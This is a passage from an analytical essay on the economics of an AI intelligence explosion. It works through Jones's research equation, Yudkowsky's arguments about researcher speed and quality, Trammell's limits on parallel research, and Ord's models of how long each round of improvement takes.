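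Earlier models of growth had in effect set β to zero. They implied that a country with more researchers would grow faster for as long as it kept them. Jones argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicted this. In Jones's version, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and steady growth requires their number to keep rising. If it rises by n percent a year, the growth rate of technology settles at (λ/β) × n percent a year. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) reviews the models built on the idea that long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows.

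If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and multiplying the number by ten makes it about 5.6 times as fast. A field needs about two and a half times as many researchers to double its pace.

The advantage in growth rate doesn't last. If β is 0.5 and a field's technology improves by 2% a year with a fixed staff, ten times the staff would improve it by about 11% a year at first. By the time technology has quadrupled, that rate has fallen by half. The larger staff still reaches every level of technology 5.6 times sooner than the smaller one would, and gets to the fourfold improvement in about 18 years instead of 100. So in this equation, extra people get through the same series of advances faster at every stage. Progress slows for them only because they reach the harder ideas earlier.

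The equation includes nothing like a critical path. With λ at 0.75, a million times as many researchers would make a century of progress in about 28 hours. Nobody believes that, but the equation allows it just as much as it allows the 18 years.

### Why speed is worth more than numbers

People who apply the equation to AI often undervalue speed by counting one researcher who thinks at ten times the normal speed as ten researchers. If everybody in a field thought ten times as fast, and their experiments also ran ten times as fast, the field would have the same history in a tenth of the time. They would duplicate one another's work exactly as much as before, so the pace would rise tenfold, while ten times as many people would raise it only 5.6-fold. If the experiments don't speed up, the gain from faster thinking is smaller and depends on how much of each step is spent waiting.

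The difference can be much larger when the work contains a long chain of thinking in which each step depends on the one before, because extra people can't split the chain. If 100 person-months of work include a chain that takes one person six months to think through, a hundred people need at least six months, while ten people who think ten times as fast might finish in one.

Yudkowsky makes the same comparison with computers. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always true. He also quotes the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. This is not an ideal example for his argument, because thinking nine times as fast wouldn't shorten a woman's pregnancy.

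### Yudkowsky's ranking

Yudkowsky went on to rank the ways in which someone might spend a given amount of computing power on minds:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Yudkowsky ranked better-designed minds first, larger or faster minds second, and more minds last. He was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson, who had pictured an economy of "ems", software copies of scanned human brains. Hanson expected such an economy to double in size every month or year, because factories can make computers faster than parents can raise workers. Yudkowsky thought copying human-level minds was the least interesting thing a civilization could do with the technology. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a formal model didn't mean he thought its effect was small.

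On brain size, Yudkowsky relies mainly on another analogy with computers. If an engineer splits a processor into ten parts with slow connections between them, the parts can't do better than the original on any problem and will do worse on many. He therefore guesses that researchers with brains four times as large would achieve more than four times as many researchers with ordinary brains would. He admits to "considerable handwaving" here, and the human data don't help much. Brain volume has a correlation of about 0.3 with general intelligence, and some of that may come from things like childhood nutrition.

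Yudkowsky has a better case for quality. No number of chimpanzees could do a person's intellectual work, and a chess player is better off with a modern program on a ten-year-old computer than with a ten-year-old program on a modern one. He even doubts that hardware speed will matter much in an intelligence explosion, since the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. So although he asked Chollet about running through a sequence "much faster", he expects most of the gain to come from thinking better. The chimpanzee comparison shows that greater numbers can't make up for some differences in quality, but it doesn't show how large the difference between AI and human researchers will be.

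Most of the evidence about the effect of adding more people comes from one chess game and one company. In Kasparov's 1999 game against the World, more than fifty thousand people took part at least once on the World Team, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said that he had never put so much effort into anything. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that the World Team had about 10^18 synapses and Kasparov about 10^14.

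That count makes the result look more lopsided than it was. Most of the five thousand voters were too weak to contribute to the analysis, so Kasparov faced perhaps a few dozen useful opponents. Yudkowsky says they played far better together than the team's best members did individually. In an update to the paper, he also concedes that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World Team's forum during the game, which he says "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". The game compares one excellent player with many ordinary ones, so it is evidence about quality versus quantity and hardly at all about speed. AI systems that could copy Kasparov's skill would also be in a different position from the World Team.

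Intel's decision not to double its research staff to halve its schedule is also weak evidence. The company may have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere, and working faster would have been expensive. Intel was spending about 17% of its sales on research. If λ is 0.75, working twice as fast takes two and a half times the staff, which would have cost about 43% of sales. A company could easily decline to pay that even in a field where nothing had to happen in order. Yudkowsky also mentions that Intel may have matched its research spending to what the industry expected of it, in which case the schedule is weak evidence of how difficult the research was.

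*TasteVal* (2026) measures one aspect of researcher quality, "taste", which is skill at choosing which experiments to run. It compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts and converts it into a compute multiplier, meaning how far better choices stretch a given amount of experimental computing. In its recent data, the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points that an AI system gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. One set of assumptions in an existing forecasting model had put the figure at about 8 points. With the faster rate, the share of the forecasting model's simulations in which improvements in taste alone make AI research accelerate rises from 51% to 88%. The result depends on assumptions about the parts of research taste that the test doesn't measure. Still, it supports the suggestion that a better mind could save thinking time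 and also need fewer experiments, which a larger or faster staff doesn't achieve by itself.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason to think the number of researchers matters. It separates progress that makes AI researchers cheaper to run from progress that makes each of them more capable. Making them cheaper allows more of them to run, so efficiency gains play the role that population growth plays in Jones's theory. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and in this model a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth if β is positive. This result is about sustained growth, however, and the first few large gains in capability could still be very valuable.

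### A ceiling on useful researchers

The number of AI researchers could grow extremely fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI systems can do research as well as people, L in Jones's equation would start rising at something like the AI rate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies similar equations to software, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies them to several linked areas of research.

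Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, thinks that these models share a mistake. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026), he points out that they let technology advance arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once. An exponent of 0.75 means extra researchers bring diminishing returns, but a large enough number of them can still produce a century of progress in 28 hours.

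A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output. But if it doubles its research staff and the two halves do the same work, it gets two copies of the same blueprint, and the second is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people do them at the same time, and combine the results. Trammell calls this parallelization.

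Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. Adding any number of today's engineers wouldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, before the robots get any better. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel. Without something like that, adding engineers can't eliminate the time the rounds take. Trammell thinks better tools, including better robots, might later make it possible to rebuild the whole factory very quickly, so he doesn't regard this as a permanent physical limit.

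Tools like the simulator are what he calls "parallelization technology". Another example is the software that Anthropic developed for running teams of AI agents, which lets one research project make good use of more computing power at a time. His proposal is that effective research equals the scarcer of two things, which are the raw research inputs and the parallelization technology available to organize them. If L is the number of researchers and P is the number that current methods can keep usefully busy, the simplest way to put the proposal into Jones's equation is

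dA/dt = δ × min(L, P)^λ × A^(1 − β)

While L is below P, this is the same as before. Once L is above P, more researchers add nothing until P rises. In practice the change would surely be gradual, with the ten-thousandth researcher adding a little less than the nine-thousandth.

Trammell thinks that P has mostly stayed ahead of L in the past, so a shortage of researchers has limited technological progress more often than a shortage of ways to organize them. That would explain why economists could leave P out. It also means there is little historical data on what happens when L rises far above P, as it might with automated research.

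### Three cases

What happens after automation depends on how quickly P rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, assuming in each that the same chips can run more AI researchers as AI systems improve.

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs. The ceiling never matters, and the standard models are right.
2. It improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
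3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Jones's equation turns these cases into a condition. Let L rise in proportion to A, and let P rise as A^π, where π = 0.5 would mean that a hundredfold improvement in technology raises the ceiling tenfold. The amount of research needed to hold growth steady rises as A^(β/λ). So growth accelerates without limit only if

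min(1, π) > β/λ

If π is 1 or more, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, as in Trammell's first case. If π is between β/λ and 1, the explosion is slower. If π equals β/λ, growth is exponential, and if it is below β/λ, growth eventually slows. If β/λ is 1 or more, there is no explosion at any value of π. Trammell notes that his argument therefore gives no reason to expect an explosion in a field where research inputs have historically grown faster than the technology they produced.

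*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses the same algebra to prove a result about AI researchers moving to other work, such as safety. As a growing share moves, the share left to improve AI falls as A^(−γ), and growth explodes only if γ is less than 1 − β/λ. The result also applies to coordination, with γ equal to 1 − π, because a researcher with nothing useful to do contributes no more than one who has moved to another project.

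At the paper's central values, the threshold is 0.279. For growth to be exponential rather than explosive, 47% of the AI researchers would have to be surplus by the time AI is ten times as capable as at the start, and 85% by the time it is a thousand times as capable. So when there are a thousand times as many researchers as at the start, an explosion requires useful work for more than about 150 times the starting number.

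Wasting a constant fraction of researchers matters much less. If half of them are always surplus, the explosion still happens, and with λ at 0.75 it takes about 1.7 times as long. An argument that coordination problems will prevent an intelligence explosion therefore has to show that they get worse as the number of researchers rises, and by how much, not just that large teams are inefficient.

Trammell doesn't estimate where the ceiling is now or how fast it would rise. His argument against the standard models seems right for extreme numbers of researchers, and the factory makes that easy to see. But it leaves open whether the ceiling would start to matter after a tenfold speedup or only after a ten-thousandfold one. He still expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and says his objection applies mainly to forecasts of when it will happen.

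### What holds up AI research

AI research, too, has to be done partly in sequence, because no realistic number of chips would let researchers run every possible experiment at once and pick the best result. A model with 10 trillion parameters has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, even if each parameter can take only two values. Trammell calculates that just storing a copy of each with today's technology would take a cube with sides more than 10^(1 trillion) kilometers long. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and to choose well they need to see the results of earlier ones.

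He identifies two more realistic bottlenecks. One is that experiments themselves contain steps that must be done in order. To train a neural network, a computer measures the network's errors, adjusts its parameters slightly, and repeats this thousands of times, with each adjustment starting from the last. More chips can make each adjustment more accurate or allow many training runs at once, but the adjustments within a run must still happen in order. Faster chips can shorten the run, and so can a training method that needs fewer adjustments. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation problems require, to argue that the difficulty is widespread. Their examples of problems whose steps can't all be done in parallel include mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequences of decisions.

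This bottleneck limits larger numbers of researchers and faster ones alike. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for its training run to finish, unless it also improves the chips or the training method. The run counts as waiting time even though it consists only of computation.

The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, divide themselves sensibly among promising directions and combine what they find. How many can do that depends on the coordination methods available, and improving those methods is itself a research problem with the same limits as any other.

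A new copy of an AI researcher can start with everything its predecessor knew, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell therefore expects that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. There would still be a limit to that number, and a population of AI researchers that keeps growing would eventually reach it.

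Trammell also lists ways AI could speed up research that don't depend on the number of researchers, so the ceiling doesn't apply to them. Individual AI systems may get smarter, and develop better research taste, much faster than people can. In some economic models, technology would benefit considerably if researchers didn't leave to start competing companies, and AI systems presumably won't. Copies of one model currently tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell thinks greater ability alone wouldn't fix this, since quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. But developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain, so he expects that AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones.

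The first item on that list matters most for Yudkowsky's question. A limit on the number of useful researchers is a serious objection to the idea that a billion ordinary AI scientists could transform everything in a week, but a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's own view, in which the number of researchers always mattered less than their speed or quality.

### Slow because of order, or because ideas are harder to find?

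Yudkowsky noticed long before Trammell that adding scientists doesn't seem to achieve much. He thought that science had changed about as much between 1930 and 1970 as between 1970 and 2010, although the later period had vastly more scientists, and he concluded that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with their number. He acknowledged that he was judging from a great distance. The passage is useful for its list of possible explanations.

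Problems may be getting harder about as fast as fields add people. Or science may consist largely of discoveries that build on other discoveries, so that once the best people are working on the best available problems, the rest have little to do. If either explanation is right, Yudkowsky says, AI systems that copy themselves onto more hardware will run into the same trouble. But the cause may also lie in people and their institutions. New ideas may have to wait for older scientists to retire. Or an organization may allow only a handful of people to be important, so that everyone else stops trying. That would explain why a company of ten can seem as innovative as one of ten thousand. Yudkowsky leans toward these social explanations, which might not apply to AI systems, but he says the sociology of science is outside his field.

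Growth records can't easily distinguish these explanations, because in each of them the number of researchers rises and progress doesn't keep up. If the number of researchers in a field grows steadily by 4% a year and its technology by 2%, the ratio λ/β in Jones's equation must be one half. That ratio fits equally well a field where extra researchers are fully useful but ideas quickly get harder to find (λ = 1, β = 2) and one where ideas get harder to find slowly but most extra researchers are redundant (λ = 0.25, β = 0.5).

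If each field had ten times as many researchers overnight, the pace would rise tenfold in the first and less than twofold in the second. Faster researchers would be worthwhile in both, at least where thinking takes most of the time, but more researchers would be worthwhile only in the first. The same history is therefore compatible with opposite advice about what to do with a million copies of an AI scientist.

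More frequent measurements over time would help, since sudden changes in the number of researchers could separate λ from β. But Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which estimates such equations in several ways for different kinds of software, reports that few areas have such data. Computer chess is one that does.

Trammell instead proposes an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and record how much progress each group makes. He suggests improving the training of NanoGPT, a small language model with public code that programmers already compete to train as efficiently as possible. The results should show at what group size extra agents start to repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination software would show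 how much that size changes, which determines which of the three cases holds.

Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same target avoids a bias against larger groups. In a fixed period, a larger group gets further and so runs into harder ideas, which would make its extra members look less useful than they are. In Jones's equation, ten times as many researchers reach any given level in 1/10^λ of the time, whatever β is.

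### Early results from AI agents

No published result yet comes close to the whole experiment, but one compares how long it takes to reach the same target. It uses Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits a program that trains a language model and checks whether the model improves. SkyPilot, which makes software for running computing jobs on many machines, gave an agent 16 GPUs, the chips used for training. The agent reached the best result in about 8 hours, and SkyPilot calculated that an agent running one experiment at a time would have taken about 72 hours.

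With 16 GPUs, the agent ran 10 to 13 experiments at a time. It tried six model widths in one round, saw the trend, and picked the best, while a sequential search would have needed six rounds. It could also see how changes interacted, which an agent testing one change at a time would tend to miss. The agent was nine times as fast with 16 times the equipment, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.79. But it used about 128 GPU-hours in total, while a single GPU would have used 72.

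This is encouraging for anyone who wants to speed up research by doing more at once, but it tests parallel experiments rather than parallel researchers, since one agent chose every experiment and had nobody to coordinate with. The sequential time was also simulated, and SkyPilot has a commercial interest in the result. The exponent might well fall at 1,600 GPUs, because the agent could run out of sensible experiments before seeing the next results.

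*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in May 2026, describes a much larger effort on a problem that people had already worked on. Two AI coding agents competed for two weeks on one version of the NanoGPT contest, where the aim is to reach a target quality in as few training steps as possible, which shortens the chain of adjustments inside the training run. The agents could change the method of adjustment, its schedule and the starting values, but not the model itself. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of GPU time. Both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and the better one reached 2,930.

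That is an improvement of 2%. It may be small because good ideas had become scarce, because each discovery depended on the one before, or because two agents with similar habits kept trying similar things. To find out which, Prime Intellect would have had to run the same contest with, say, one agent and then fifty, and compare how long they took.

An agent that helps only a little may still be worth running if it is cheap. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become the better value. METR estimates that each further 1% of improvement on NanoGPT costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. An agent might find the first few percent for much less and then stop making progress. Spending more on agents would then achieve little, even if each one were far cheaper than a person.

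METR has pointed out that public records like the contest's history make it possible to compare agents' contributions with what people achieved over a longer time. *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind Trammell's article, suggests using such records to study the order of improvements directly, by checking how past ones depend on one another. If two improvements each give the same benefit with or without the other, two teams could have found them at the same time. If the later one is useless without the earlier one, probably nobody would have found it first, however many people had been looking.

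## What happens when each advance speeds up the next

Earlier examples compared people with a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster throughout. In the process Good described, the researchers start out about as fast as people, and their own discoveries speed them up. The steps could keep getting quicker forever, or only until something other than thinking takes up most of each step. If the discoveries also get harder, the steps might hardly get quicker at all.

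### Moore's law when the researchers run on chips

For decades, engineers doubled the computing power of chips roughly every 18 months, a trend called Moore's law. The engineers thought no faster at the end of that period than at the beginning. Suppose instead that the researchers are software running on the chips they design. In Yudkowsky's version of this thought experiment, the first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take 9 calendar months. The doubling after that takes 4.5 months, the next takes 2.25, and so on. The total time stays below 36 months, however many doublings there are.

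The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff, who published a model of it in 1985, and to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who improved the model around 2000. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls it the most compelling argument for expecting an intelligence explosion. He quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, whose central line is "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Subjective time is time as the researchers experience it. Moore's law describes how much engineers achieve in a given amount of work, and it holds in calendar years only because people think at a constant speed.

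If the researchers could use each small improvement the moment they made it, without waiting for a full doubling, the limit would come even sooner. After t months their speed, compared with the start, would be

speed = 1/(1 − t/26)

They would be twice as fast after 13 months, and the curve would rise without bound as it approached month 26. Mathematicians call the line it approaches a vertical asymptote and this behavior a singularity.

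Nobody in the debate expects infinite speed, and Yudkowsky says we might not believe the 36 months as an estimate either. He concludes from it only that research should go substantially faster once researchers can use their results to speed themselves up.

### Kurzweil's answer

Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph that extended Moore's law far into the future. It showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain, then becoming a thousand times as powerful, and then a billion times, all at the same pace. Yudkowsky wanted to know why the pace wouldn't change once there were minds with that much computing power. Kurzweil replied that superhuman machines were what would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky took this to mean that chips would become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became more capable, so the two effects would cancel out. He notes that Kurzweil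 was answering on the spot and may not have held to this view.

Yudkowsky objected that there is no reason for the two effects to match. Nobody has measured how hard each generation of chips was to design, only how quickly human engineers designed it. He then imagined minds running a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and 20.9 hours would give them as much thinking time as the period from Socrates' birth to Turing's death. He asked whether their next generation of chips would still take a year and a half.

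This is a good objection to the view that the passage of time itself causes progress. It is less useful for estimating how long the chips would take, because Yudkowsky specifies that the million-fold speedup applies to thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world. New chips need factories, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hardware improvements typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

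Yudkowsky also argued that if the difficulty of designing chips had been rising fast enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers should have managed only slower-than-exponential progress. That follows only if the amount of research stayed the same. By his own account, Intel's investment in research and factories grew exponentially, so extra people and money could have made up for the growing difficulty.

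### The condition for runaway growth

Jones's equation, in which λ measures how much extra researchers help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find, makes Kurzweil's answer precise. Let C be the amount of computing power available for research, and let A be the amount of research that AI systems do with each unit of it. If AI systems do all the research, the number of researchers is

L = C × A

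Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Even with C fixed, the growth rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β. A 1% improvement in efficiency has the effect of adding 1% more researchers, which raises the growth rate by about λ percent, but new ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it by about β percent. If λ is less than β, growth slows. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, as Kurzweil suggested, but that would be an unlikely coincidence, as Yudkowsky said, since nothing requires the two numbers to be equal.

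The table shows the effect when λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of A takes a year. In the last column, the number of researchers stays fixed, so better AI doesn't help produce even better AI.

| β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings | Ten doublings with a fixed number of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% shorter | about 5 years | about 75 years |
| 0.75 | the same | 10 years | about 260 years |
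| 1 | 19% longer | about 25 years | about 1,000 years |

Growth runs away only in the top row, where every possible doubling would be over in a little more than six years. But the feedback also makes an enormous difference in the bottom row, where growth slows down. AI researchers could therefore get through the sequence much faster than people even if growth did not run away and each doubling took longer than the last.

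Growth records give some evidence about the ratio λ/β, since in Jones's model technology grows λ/β times as fast as the research effort behind it. Yudkowsky notes that computing power has doubled in less time than investment in chips has, which would put the ratio above 1. For AI software, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of research. They calculate that if the ratio stayed at such levels after full automation and nothing else limited progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the uncertainty is large, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists an estimate of only 0.83 for computer chess. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can be useful at once would also make the condition harder to meet.

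Ord points out that A measures efficiency here, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor and leaves out gains in intelligence. He thinks of it as something like a lower bound, because the same AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

### Improvements come in rounds

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain speeds up research at once. In practice, somebody has to design a new AI system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, a term from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps.

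Suppose an AI system with capability A can add A² to its capability in each round. Starting from 1, its capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million, but it is still finite after every round. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², capability reaches infinity by the end of the first round. So a continuous equation can predict a singularity that disappears when we account for the length of the rounds. If every round takes at least some fixed amount of time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

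A singularity is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and let ΔAₙ be the gain in that round. Ord proves that capability reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if two things are true:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because it allows infinitely many rounds in a finite time.
- The sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite, so the gains eventually pass every level.

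Both conditions are necessary. Without the Zeno condition, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and if the gains have a finite total, even infinitely many rounds leave capability below some ceiling. Together the conditions are also sufficient, because when both hold, all the rounds finish by a certain date and raise capability past every finite level.

An endless series of shrinking rounds fits into a finite time only if the rounds shrink quickly enough. If they last 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, with round n taking 12/n months, the total grows without limit, although very slowly. A thousand rounds take about seven and a half years, and a million take a little over fourteen. If round n takes 12/n² months instead, all the rounds together take less than 20 months. Moravec found the same distinction for chips, where a singularity follows if the nth generation of machines is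 n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

The gains, by contrast, can be small. Adding 1 each time is enough, and so is adding 1/n, provided that the supply of improvements is unlimited and the rounds get shorter fast enough. This fits Yudkowsky's question to Chollet, which was about how fast a more powerful intelligence could get through a sequence, not about the size of its steps.

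But whether a process has a singularity in Ord's sense is a poor guide to what would happen over a few years. He compares two processes. In the first, each round multiplies A by 2^A, and the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first, which is slightly too slow to produce a singularity. In the second, the nth round adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, which is just fast enough. If A starts at 1 and the first round takes a month in both, the first process produces a number with 620 digits in about two months. The second takes more than eight years to reach its singularity, and after 13 months and a million rounds it has added only about 14 to A.

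### A minimum length for each round

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can already revise its own scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and organizes its work, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and he expects the gains from revising it to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print circuits on chips could take decades. Further progress might shorten these times a good deal but still leave a minimum for each.

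Suppose the first doubling takes 24 months and the next three take 12, 6 and 3. After that, every doubling takes 3 months because it includes a step that nobody can shorten. The table compares this case with one where every doubling takes 24 months and one where the time per doubling keeps halving forever. It counts only completed doublings.

| Month | Every round 24 months | Rounds halve down to 3 months | Rounds halve forever |
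|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 45 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | 4 | 32 | no limit |
| 72 | 8 | 8,192 | – |
| 96 | 16 | about 2 million | – |

The three-month minimum prevents a singularity, but growth continues by a factor of 16 every year. After eight years the total is more than 100,000 times what the original pace would have produced. Showing that rounds can't shrink to nothing therefore rules out infinite progress in finite time, but gives little reason to expect slow progress.

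The three-month figure has a basis in current practice, since large training runs can take that long or longer, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers may be able to shorten or avoid this delay, for example by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by finding more efficient training methods. But Chan and colleagues say nobody has direct evidence of how much such delays would slow progress.

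*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result for a model in which improvements help research only after a delay. It uses a reproduction number, an idea borrowed from epidemiology, to measure how much an improvement speeds up later research relative to how much harder that research has become. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. At a value of 2, a small gain can double at most once per cycle, however many researchers and computers the developer has. At 1.2, doubling takes almost four cycles, or about 11 months if each cycle takes three. Extra staff and computing power speed up research but don't change the reproduction number, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that AI's self-improvement is compounding.

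### What the researchers would notice

Hutter, a computer scientist, asked how such an explosion would look to those taking part in it. If their surroundings speed up exactly as much as they do, they notice nothing unusual. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the researchers design one generation of chips every 18 months of their own time, just as people did, so they never see progress accelerate. People outside seem to them to move more and more slowly, and the endless series of chip generations fits into 36 months on our calendar.

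That changes once there is something the researchers can't speed up. In the example with the three-month minimum, the first four doublings each take 24 months of the researchers' own time. By the fifth, they are running 16 times as fast as at the start, so three calendar months feel like four years to them. The tenth doubling feels like 128 years. Outsiders see technology double every three months, but the researchers experience something closer to stagnation.

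They could use those 128 years to think, but Hutter doubts that this would help without limit. Someone whose mind speeds up while the world does not gets less new information per hour of thought. Their decisions should improve because they have more time to consider each observation but, as Sosin also worried, there may be only so much to learn from a fixed amount of evidence.

Hutter also separates speed from intelligence. A program that gives the same answers as another in half the time is faster, but he questions whether it is more intelligent. He thought an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stayed fixed, however much algorithms improved. This conflicts with the models of AI software, which hold computing power fixed and still allow an explosion. Hutter offered little argument for this view, and algorithms have since improved a great deal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues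 report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. But they add that progress in algorithms has historically depended on developers having more and more computing power, so the figure doesn't show how far algorithms could improve without it.

### When the gains run out

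An intelligence explosion could also end because few improvements are left to make. Ord expects it might go through several phases. At the start, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at human speed. As AI systems take over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, the attainable gains run out and capability levels off. This assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, capability grows linearly in the machine-speed phase.

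Suppose that only ten doublings are possible in the example with the three-month minimum. At the original pace they would take 20 years. If each round takes half as long as the last until it reaches the minimum, they take five years and three months. Without the minimum, they take just under four years. The singularity therefore saves only about 15 months, while the general speedup saves more than 14 years. When the supply of improvements is limited, it matters much less whether a singularity is mathematically possible.

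Ord thinks people too readily assume that an explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information about some skills, particularly those that people don't put into words. The process might also stall early because of some weakness in the AI system that started it, so two explosions could stop at quite different levels.

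In Burtsev's model, each further gain gets harder as researchers near the limit of a particular approach, and the reproduction number falls below 1. A major scientific or architectural advance can move the limit further away and start the process again. Whether an explosion lasts therefore depends partly on whether the improved AI systems can find new approaches as quickly as they use up old ones. Burtsev doesn't try to estimate this.

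### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

With L = C × A, enough weak AI researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops that assumption by dividing research into many tasks, some that AI systems can do and others that only people can. Capability is the share of tasks that AI systems can do at all. Efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The tasks depend on one another, so more work on one only partly makes up for less on another.

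If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. Assuming unlimited free AI labor and the paper's central value for how well one task can replace another, automating half of the tasks would raise research output to about 6 times the human level, automating 90% to about 370 times, and automating 99% to about 130,000 times. Much of the benefit therefore comes from automating the last few tasks.

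Capability gains alone can't sustain growth either, because they only spread the same computing power over more kinds of work. An explosion therefore needs

λ × η > β and λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

A 1% advance in technology makes AI labor η% more efficient and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. The number σ, here 0.61, measures how easily one task can make up for another. The first inequality is the condition λ > β again, adjusted for how much each advance improves efficiency. The second is the same kind of condition for capability. Very fast progress in either efficiency or capability can't make up for slow progress in the other.

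In each case, progress has to make up for the extra research that harder ideas require, and a return of 1 would be just enough. The paper estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure comes from comparing two growth rates, since AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. The plausible range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the return could easily be above or below 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of the paper's simulations, but the paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

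The more reliable result is that efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. This suggests that the outcome depends more on how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run than on how quickly they learn new tasks. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which may be one of the main bottlenecks. It also treats an AI system with better judgment than any human researcher as just a cheaper way to do the same task. If a better mind can skip whole experiments, as Yudkowsky expects, the model would understate its effect.

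### Loops that run through the rest of the economy

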